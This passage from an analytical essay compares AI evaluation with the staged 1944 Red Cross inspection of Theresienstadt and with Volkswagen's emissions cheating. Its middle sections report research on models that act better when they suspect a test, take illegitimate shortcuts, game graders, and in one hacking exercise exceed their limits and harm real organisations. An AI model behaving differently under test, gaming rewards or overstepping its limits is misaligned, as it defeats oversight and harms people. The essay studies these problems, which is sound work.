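Publishing a report also lets people correct it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR then published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and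 advised readers to use the original. Anyone can therefore see what was wrong with the first version, whereas in 1944 the World Jewish Congress had to dispute a report it had seen only in part.

### Whether disclosing the limits is enough

Companies have some good reasons to redact. A report may describe unfixed security flaws, personal information about staff, or details that would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information protects Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for it. If Amodei is right that developers need to slow down, publishing a faster way to train models would do harm.

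This reason for redaction covers nearly everything about how a company does AI research, which was the subject of METR's assessment. A reason that removes most of the evidence on the main question needs closer checking than one that removes an engineer's name. Readers cannot check it because they cannot see the redacted text.

Telling readers about a report's limits prevents one of the worst failures of 1944. Rossel's report gave readers no way to know that he had been unable to check whether people left the ghetto. Readers of METR's assessment know that most of the strongest evidence is missing, so they can treat the conclusions as METR's judgement rather than as proven by the published evidence.

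How much this helps depends on what the evaluator is allowed to disclose. A note that the company removed some material is close to useless, since nearly every report will carry one. METR's October review was much more helpful because METR told readers that the missing evidence showed the monitoring was worse than it looked. Evaluators should be free to say whether the missing evidence supports or weakens each important conclusion, since this reveals very little that a competitor could use.

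But even when an evaluator describes well what was cut from a report, readers still have to trust the evaluator, whose future access may depend on the company. They would have more reason to trust it if a second evaluator or a government body read the complete report and confirmed that each cut was made on the agreed grounds. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see Transluce's uncut findings, but it is not independent enough to settle whether OpenAI cut too much.

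The Forum's time limit would help with the rest. Some details, such as information about weapons or individuals, should stay secret for longer, but most research methods lose their value to competitors within a few years. If Anthropic then released the redacted November evidence, other researchers could check METR's interpretation and see which cuts had protected a secret and which had only spared the company embarrassment.

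## AI systems that behave differently when tested

The SS staged the Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt. An AI model can mislead evaluators even if no one stages anything. A developer may hide nothing and let evaluators test whatever they like, but they may still see untypical behaviour if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. The car industry has a well-documented case of a product that could detect tests, although its maker had built in that ability.

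### Volkswagen's defeat device

Regulators traditionally measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds and nobody needed to steer. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this test. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in a notice of violation on 18 September 2015 that the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" that weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

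An inspector who tested cars only in the laboratory could not have caught this, even by arriving unannounced or picking cars at random from a dealer, because every affected car carried the software and would have passed.

The discovery came from road tests that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned from West Virginia University. The university drove three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. In its 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so ordinary driving could not explain the other two cars' excess emissions.

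The gap did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. Californian regulators then retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much, so they and the federal agency withheld approval of the 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

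### Three claims that need different evidence

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Some definitions, such as the one in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), also include the model adapting its behaviour. These definitions combine two claims, but researchers have to test separately whether a model suspects a test and whether that suspicion changes its behaviour. A critic who accuses a developer of staging also has to show that the developer intended the change.

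Volkswagen's code showed how the software recognised a test, road measurements showed that the cars behaved differently outside one, and the company admitted that this was intentional. The mechanism, the difference in behaviour and the intent are all harder to establish for a large AI model, because it has no short list of inputs for an engineer to inspect.

### Whether a model suspects a test

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show how often the model concluded that it was being tested. The figure also comes only from tests. If the model considered the same possibility in 96% of its conversations with customers, it would not be distinguishing tests from ordinary use, as Volkswagen's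 software had to do to be useful to the company.

Researchers mainly measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for mentions of tests in its written reasoning, asking it afterwards, or examining its internal activity. These methods can give opposite results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two earlier Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths. Asking afterwards can also mislead, because a model that identifies a test when questioned may not have noticed it while working.

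A model's internal activity might show whether it has recognized a test, but the tools for reading that activity are not good enough yet. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a § in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They checked whether three families of methods could predict the mark from the model's internal activity. None did so reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

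The marks also show that recognition can be uneven. In one set-up, the model marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, but only 0.2% of tasks in a safety test where it acted as an agent in an invented workplace. It also marked 14.8% of conversations with real chatbot users. This was one fairly small model with special training, so the rates don't carry over to Mythos 5.2, but they suggest that a single percentage for "evaluation awareness" means little without a description of the test.

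*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models without training them to signal anything. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could, at its best, tell which was which more than 70% of the time for every model, against 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the classifier may partly have picked up differences in subject or style.

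### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

To test whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers have to change the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research did this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed statements about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such statements, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both results suggest that o3 acts covertly less often when it suspects a test, and their agreement makes a fluke less likely. Other models may differ. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models.

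A second technique, steering, suppresses the internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested. Anthropic tried it on Opus 4.6 and a preview of Mythos and, according to Apollo, found some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. This result is harder to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found neurons that carry both awareness of tests and the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Suppressing those neurons could therefore directly make a model more compliant with such requests, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

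Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests checked how an agent responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models succeeded less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's objective changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

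An experiment with an Anthropic model seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The figures for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. The work covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives better than it first appears.

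A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakenly believed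 its targets were simulated would do just as much damage outside a test.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could have come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Either would lower the rate of bad behaviour in a test, so repeating the test cannot distinguish between them.

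*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) examines the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator reads the model's internal activity and a judge scores the transcript. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the company barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a choice "shaped" by awareness might be a decision to refuse a dangerous request or just a remark that the scenario looked artificial.

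### Whether the developer intended it

Evaluation awareness can appear without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues examined successive checkpoints of Olmo, an open family of models, and found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones before any fine-tuning. The distinction became clearer after training on example answers.

OpenAI and Apollo examined checkpoints from the training that built o3's abilities, before the model had any safety training, the Chinese technology site IT168 reported in July 2026. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that earns rewards for high scores can learn to work out what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number and it answered 4, because leftover data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

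A particular company could still deliberately train a model to behave well only in settings that resemble tests, and an outsider examining the finished model might see the same behaviour that accidental learning produces. Evidence of intent would have to come from other sources, such as the training data, the rules for rewarding the model, or messages between staff.

A company might also discover that its good results depend on the model recognising the test, then publish them without saying so. That would be a showcase even though nobody built it on purpose. Anthropic has at least disclosed, in the limitations of its August risk report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Anthropic also states, in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, that Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. A stated aim is weak evidence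 of what training achieved, but it gives evaluators a definite claim to check.

### How an honest inspection can go wrong

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of sessions when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. Suppose too that it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation sessions and 10% of ordinary ones. The rate that anyone observes is a mixture:

observed rate = share suspecting × 5% + share not suspecting × 20%

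The evaluator will find misbehaviour in about 5.6% of sessions, and customers will find it in 18.5%. These numbers are invented, except for the 96%, which is used here as the rate at which the model actually suspects a test. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicion would not affect the result, however common it was. A high figure for awareness therefore does not by itself show that a test is misleading.

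In the example, the developer has hidden nothing, and more access of the usual kind does not help. The evaluator can choose the model version, draw tasks at random, arrive unannounced and run 10,000 sessions instead of 100. Every session is still a test, so the result will stay near 5.6%, with less uncertainty. Random selection only removes the host's influence over which sessions the evaluator sees.

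An evaluator who cannot rule out that a model behaves differently when tested should say so. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

Apollo argues that evaluators should assume that a model is always aware of being tested, and that this awareness always affects the results of tests that rely on its outputs alone. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that this is not always true, but it is a sensible precaution with a model that nobody has studied. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity and any steering tools that the company uses in its own tests. With these, evaluators could at least measure how much the model's behaviour changes with its suspicion that it is being tested.

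### Records from ordinary use

Logs of ordinary use are the closest thing AI evaluators have to the road tests of Volkswagen's cars. They record what a model did when people gave it real work, usually without signs of a test. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between how its models behave in safety tests and in real use. This comparison can reveal that a test is misleading even if nobody knows whether the model detected the test, just as the researchers in West Virginia could find the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions without seeing its code.

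A portable instrument measures nitrogen oxides in much the same way in a laboratory and on a road, but no comparable instrument measures deception. Somebody has to read a log and judge whether an agent misled its user, often without knowing what the user wanted or what happened next. The tasks in tests and in real use also differ. If customers mostly ask for easy things, a model may deceive less often in real use simply because fewer situations encourage deception, so evaluators have to compare deception rates in similar situations.

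Reviewers of logs can also miss rare failures. If they examine 10,000 random sessions and find no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For a service with a million sessions a day, that would allow about 300 serious failures daily. Logs also cover only situations that have already come up, so evaluators still need tests for those that have not, such as a model's first real chance to do great damage.

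Outsiders may have trouble getting the logs. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions exempt customers' data, for good privacy reasons. Because an unreleased model has no customers, evaluators depend on records of how the company's own staff use it. Staff may use a model mainly for coding and research, so those records can miss problems that would appear in public use.

Finally, a model may suspect a test when there isn't one. The marks on real users' conversations suggest this, although some of those users may have been testing a chatbot themselves. Records from ordinary use therefore include some sessions that the model treated as tests. Evaluators can still use the records to predict what customers will meet, because those sessions are part of ordinary use, but they cannot treat the records as a sample of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

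## How far the 1944 case carries over

The June 1944 visit was one inspection of one town, so it can prove only a limited amount about inspections in general. Three foreign visitors spent eight hours at a site from which the SS had deported about 70,000 people, and one of them reported that nobody normally left. Still, this one case is enough to refute a rule that respectable outsiders who visit a site will uncover very serious wrongdoing.

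The 1944 visit alone cannot show how often inspections fail like this, or which feature caused the failure. The SS had months to prepare, chose the route and threatened the witnesses, and the ICRC sent an inexperienced delegate. Fixing any one of these problems might or might not have changed the result. Other Red Cross visits to Nazi camps are the closest thing to a test, because the host was much the same but some of these features differed.

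### Four inspections compared

| Visit | Notice | Route | Witnesses | Inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Red Cross, Theresienstadt, June 1943 | The SS agreed to it beforehand | A German Foreign Ministry official acted as guide | Unclear | Walther Georg Hartmann and his deputy | Hartmann privately described dreadful conditions |
| ICRC, Drancy, 10 May 1944 | Probably announced, like other ICRC visits | Unclear, but photographs show the courtyard and the kitchen queue | Unclear | Jacques de Morsier, a delegate | Favourable and badly wrong |
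| ICRC and Danish officials, Theresienstadt, 23 June 1944 | Months for the SS, four days for the ICRC | The SS planned and checked it | Eppstein and Danish prisoners, all under threat | Rossel, Hvass and Juel-Henningsen | Favourable, and Rossel denied the deportations |
| ICRC, Theresienstadt, 6 and 21 April 1945 | At least 16 days before the first visit | SS officers led the first tour | A German security chief and the head of the Jewish council | Otto Lehner and Paul Dunant, delegates | Favourable, and both endorsed Rossel |

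### The German Red Cross in 1943

According to Rothkirchen, Hartmann found the ghetto "frightfully overcrowded" and its medical care completely inadequate, which conflicts with Palmieri's statement that the German Red Cross thought conditions acceptable.

Hartmann's own words are better evidence than Palmieri's version, which is half a sentence long and cites no source. The two accounts may still be compatible. The German Red Cross, whose head was an SS general, claimed that Theresienstadt had enough food and did not need parcels. Palmieri may be following that official line, though this is a guess.

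Hartmann got closer to the truth than three foreigners did a year later, although he was a Nazi Party member with a guide from the German government and few people designing an inspection would have chosen him.

The main Beautification had not yet begun, which probably helped him. Eichmann had wanted the 1943 visit to help hide the murders, but according to Favez it made the German Red Cross more suspicious. The SS may have learned from that failure and made the deception harder for the 1944 inspectors to detect.

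### Drancy

Drancy, a housing estate near Paris, was the main internment camp for Jews in France. According to the ICRC's *The Drancy file*, nearly 70,000 people passed through it between August 1941 and August 1944, and about 65,000 of them were deported to Auschwitz or Sobibor.

Jacques de Morsier visited the Drancy camp for the ICRC six weeks before Rossel went to Theresienstadt. He wrote that the SS commandant, Alois Brunner, had had a fairly difficult start because he wanted to end bad habits in the camp. He also wrote that internees' money was kept in a safe, and that they were given a receipt and promised the money back on release. They never got it back. Eichmann had sent Brunner there to speed up the deportations, and the last train left with 51 people on 17 August 1944. De Morsier could see that the camp issued receipts, but he could not check whether it would honour them.

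The ICRC already held evidence that could have corrected de Morsier. Between June and September 1943, the French Red Cross had sent it index cards on about 35,000 people deported from Drancy. Camp staff had filled out a card for each person on arrival and later added the date of deportation. The ICRC used the cards to trace individuals, so it divided most of them among its national sections in Geneva. Sorting them by deportation date would have shown whole trainloads leaving, three a week in the summer of 1942. It is unclear whether anybody told de Morsier about the cards. They gradually got mixed up with other papers, and archivists rediscovered them in 1996.

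Eleven weeks after the Drancy visit, a Dr J. de Morsier, presumably the same man, inspected a camp for captured British and American soldiers at Châlons-sur-Marne. The ICRC's *Stalag 194 Nancy* records that the camp held 1,037 prisoners that morning but only 807 when he arrived at about ten, because 230 had just left for the station. A similar record at Theresienstadt would have exposed the deportations from there. The count at Châlons suggests that de Morsier knew how to keep track of departures, but it does not show that he could have got such a count at Drancy, because the guards at Châlons had little reason to hide a routine transfer.

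### How the 1945 delegates relied on Rossel

The SS put Theresienstadt on show again in the last weeks of the war. Shlain writes in *Liberation of Ghetto Theresienstadt* that Himmler wanted the town to represent the conditions of Jews in all the camps. Eichmann toured it on 5 March 1945 and decided that the SS could show it once more. A smaller beautification began in mid-March, and the visit was confirmed on 21 March.

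Around the same time, an SS man ordered prisoners to prepare sealed rooms in the fortifications. Shlain believes these rooms were meant to become gas chambers. Benjamin Murmelstein, who had replaced Eppstein as head of the council, confronted the commandant about the work, and the SS never carried out the plan.

On 6 April, Hans Günther of the SS led Lehner and Dunant around the town. Weinmann, a security chief, spoke about the population and concealed how many people the SS had deported. Murmelstein could not contradict him, but as the visitors left he told them he feared for the settlement's future. Like Eppstein's remark about there being "no way out", this warning was easy to miss.

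Lehner reported a very favourable impression, referred his readers to Rossel's report and added that "nothing has changed in the meantime". The SS had deported about 18,000 people since Rossel's report. Lehner put the number at 10,000 and wrote that the deportees were helping to enlarge Auschwitz or working in its administration, although Soviet troops had captured Auschwitz in January. He endorsed Rossel's report even though his own figure contradicted Rossel's claim that nobody normally left. He also wrote that Eppstein had been transferred to the east, but the SS had shot him.

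Lehner had less excuse than Rossel. In February 1945 the SS had released 1,200 Theresienstadt prisoners to Switzerland, where they said the 1944 visit had been staged. Newspapers in several countries covered their release. A headcount would also have helped, because about 28,000 people had lived in the town when Rossel came and only 17,000 or 18,000 were there in early April, even after new arrivals from Slovakia and Hungary.

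Dunant was more careful. He wrote that the living conditions were less interesting than whether the ghetto had been a transit camp and how many people had left for the east. But after his second visit, on 21 April, he confirmed the findings of Rossel and Lehner and denied that the visits had been staged.

The ICRC's presence still did some good. A delegate brought two truckloads of food on 2 April, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum records that the Red Cross took over running the camp on 2 May, before the SS fled.

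A second inspection adds little if it starts from the conclusions of the first. If a pass is 4.5 times as likely at a good site as at a bad one, as in the earlier example, two independent passes would raise an observer's confidence that the site is good from 50% to 95%. If the second inspector simply adopts the first one's findings, that confidence should rise only to 82%, the same as after one pass. AI evaluators run a similar risk if they all work from transcripts that the same company selected.

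Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Under that rule, Rossel's finding would have lapsed on 28 September 1944, when the large deportations resumed, and Lehner could not have relied on it. For the rule to work, someone would still have had to tell the ICRC about the deportations.

### What the comparison can and cannot separate

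Four visits are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Hartmann had an official guide and the SS's consent and still got a better result, so neither guarantees a false report. But the state of the town, the inspector's background and the privacy of what he said all differed from 1944, and any of them could explain why.

The other visits cast doubt on a popular explanation that the ICRC failed in 1944 because Rossel was inexperienced. The ICRC had appointed Dunant especially for Theresienstadt, and he still endorsed Rossel's findings. Experience may well have helped, but it was not enough when the delegate had no independent way to check what the Germans told him.

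### The selection effect

People still discuss the 1944 visit because the deception came to light, and this makes it a poor guide to how common such deceptions are. The number of cases that become known depends on several quantities:

exposed deceptions = inspections × share staged × share of those exposed

Someone who knows only ten famous cases of exposed deception cannot tell how many inspections took place, how often hosts staged them, or how often outsiders exposed the staging. Hosts could have staged 1% of 10,000 inspections and outsiders exposed a tenth of those, or hosts could have staged 20% of 100 inspections and outsiders exposed half.

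The bias can run in either direction. A perfect deception never becomes known, so the true number may be higher than the record suggests. But inspections that went normally get little attention, which can make deception look more common than it was. ICRC delegates made thousands of visits to prisoner-of-war camps during the war, and hardly anyone remembers them. On one routine visit, according to the ICRC report, the delegate interviewed the prisoners' leader "without witnesses", recorded complaints about the food, and rated the camp "averagely good".

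The Theresienstadt visit was also unusual among the ICRC's visits to Nazi concentration camps. Farré's *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* (2012) lists several others, including visits to Dachau in 1938, to Buchenwald in 1940, and to both in the summer of 1944. Farré thinks the ICRC was "probably allowing itself to be duped", because its visits to the camps usually consisted of a meeting with the officers, without a real assessment of conditions.

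The SS staged an elaborate showcase at Theresienstadt because Danish pressure had made the visit hard to refuse and because the SS wanted to use it. A commandant who could keep a delegate in his office did not need a showcase, and restricting access like this was probably a much more common way of hiding conditions. It is also the more likely problem at an AI developer, because a company can leave a system out of an agreement much more easily than it can build a convincing fake.

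### How AI developers differ from the SS

The biggest difference is coercion. The SS could kill any prisoner who told a visitor the truth, while an employee of an AI company can resign, hire a lawyer or talk to a journalist. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 responded with an open letter. This freedom matters because people are more likely to speak when they are safe from reprisal, as the 1,200 prisoners released in February 1945 did about the staged visit once the SS could no longer reach them.

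Large deceptions are hard to sustain when the people involved are free to leave. Suppose each person who knows about a deception has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If 500 people know, someone will almost certainly reveal it within the year, but if only ten know, the chance is about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company would struggle to fake a whole safety programme, while a few managers might quietly decide which training runs an evaluator sees.

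The two hosts also differ greatly in what they have to hide and how far they would go to hide it. The SS was concealing mass murder and was willing to deport 7,503 people to make a town look less crowded. An AI company ordinarily wants to please customers, investors and regulators, and would not go nearly so far to impress a visitor. Readers who treat AI developers like the SS will therefore trust honest audits too little, because passing an audit is weaker evidence of good conduct when more companies are deceptive. Suppose half of all companies are good, and that 90% of good companies, 20% of careless ones and 80% of deceptive ones pass an audit. If 45% of all companies are careless and 5% are deceptive, a pass raises the chance that a company is good from 50% to 78%. If 10% are careless and 40% are deceptive, a pass raises that chance to only 57%.

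AI evaluators are also much better prepared than Rossel was, and they can test some of a company's claims themselves. However, they have closer ties to the companies than he had to the SS.

Digital records give AI evaluators more to check than the Red Cross visitors had in 1944, but this difference is smaller than it looks. The Nazi system also produced many records, including transport lists and the Drancy cards. The records that could have exposed the deportations existed in 1944, and some were in Geneva. Better records will help AI evaluators only if the evaluators can get them and somebody compares them with the company's claims.

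Lawful secrets make an AI developer harder to inspect. If the SS had refused to show Rossel its transport lists, he would have had good reason to suspect the worst. An AI company may refuse a similar request because the records would help its competitors. If dishonest hosts refused 90% of requests and honest hosts refused 5%, a dishonest host would be 18 times as likely to refuse as an honest one. If honest companies refused 60% of requests to protect trade secrets, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and a refusal would be only weak evidence of dishonesty.

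If inspectors accepted strict confidentiality terms, as financial auditors do, honest companies would have less reason to refuse an inspection, and a refusal would again be stronger evidence that a company had something to hide.

### What the two settings share

In both settings, the host helps write the rules of its own inspection. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers could "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use confidential information. They added that the contracts were usually ad hoc and their terms rarely public. Apollo and Transluce have since published important terms of their work at OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides most of what they may see.

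Inspectors in both settings also depend on the host for future access. The ICRC needed visits to take place in order to feed people, whether or not those visits revealed anything. Farré explains that most of its relief supplies came from the United States and Canada and had to pass through the Allied blockade. The blockade authorities did not want the food to end up in German hands, so they made visits by ICRC delegates a condition for importing parcels for deported people. In early 1944, the ICRC received money from an American Jewish charity for this work and spent 119,000 Swiss francs of it on parcels for Theresienstadt.

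An evaluator can end up in the same position if a visit has a second purpose. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a strong reason to accept them. A company that failed an audit could then lose a large contract, and an auditor who wanted more work would know this.

A host can also withdraw access from an inspector who learns too much. In October 1941 the French Red Cross got a social worker, Annette Monod, into Drancy, where she set up services for the internees and carried news to their families. Of all the Red Cross workers described here, she came closest to being embedded. The Germans disapproved of her diligence and shut down the Red Cross branch in February 1942. AI companies have nothing like that power over people's lives, but they can decline to renew an agreement. A contract that prevents the company from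 ending it over unwelcome questions would protect evaluators better.

Favourable inspections are valuable publicity in both settings and can weaken other people's warnings. Around the time of Rossel's visit, a report by two Auschwitz escapees, Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, reached Switzerland. It accurately described the murder of people deported from Theresienstadt. Miroslav Kárný argued that Rossel's insistence that nobody was deported made the escapees less credible. The effect is hard to measure because the ICRC kept Rossel's report secret and only parts of it leaked. But an AI company could easily use a clean assessment in the same way, by citing it against an employee who warns about something the assessors never examined.

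### Does the comparison assume bad faith?

A developer could reasonably object that any comparison with Theresienstadt presumes its guilt. The SS set out to deceive, and nearly everything the visitors saw served that purpose. An AI company that lets evaluators work in its offices and publish criticism is doing something the SS never did. Calling the company's tidy documents a showcase can make ordinary preparation look like evidence of fraud.

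The structural argument requires only that the company wants to look good and has some control over what the inspectors see. It does not require fraud, because even honest people in that position can produce a misleading picture, for example by picking the transcripts that are easiest to follow, which may also be the ones in which the model behaved well.

This reply relies on an incentive to look good, which exists almost everywhere, from restaurants to hospitals, so it cannot show that the problem at AI companies is severe. The Danish hospital trial found no detectable difference between announced and unannounced inspections, even though hospitals have the same incentive. To show that a particular arrangement misleads people, a critic needs evidence from that arrangement, such as Apollo's complaint about the narrowed pilot or METR's finding that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring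 look weaker.

The Gujarat pollution audits are a fairer comparison in several ways. They involved ordinary businesses with ordinary motives, and the researchers measured how often the auditors were wrong. The 1944 visit provides no error rate, but historians know in unusual detail what the SS did to the town, what the inspector wrote and what was happening to the prisoners, while outsiders see only the report from most inspections.

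Applying the comparison carelessly could also do harm. If readers dismiss every favourable assessment as another Theresienstadt, a company gains nothing by letting evaluators in, and may decide it would rather be criticised for secrecy than for staging. A careful reader would ask whether a worse company could have got the same favourable report on the same terms, which doesn't accuse anyone of staging.
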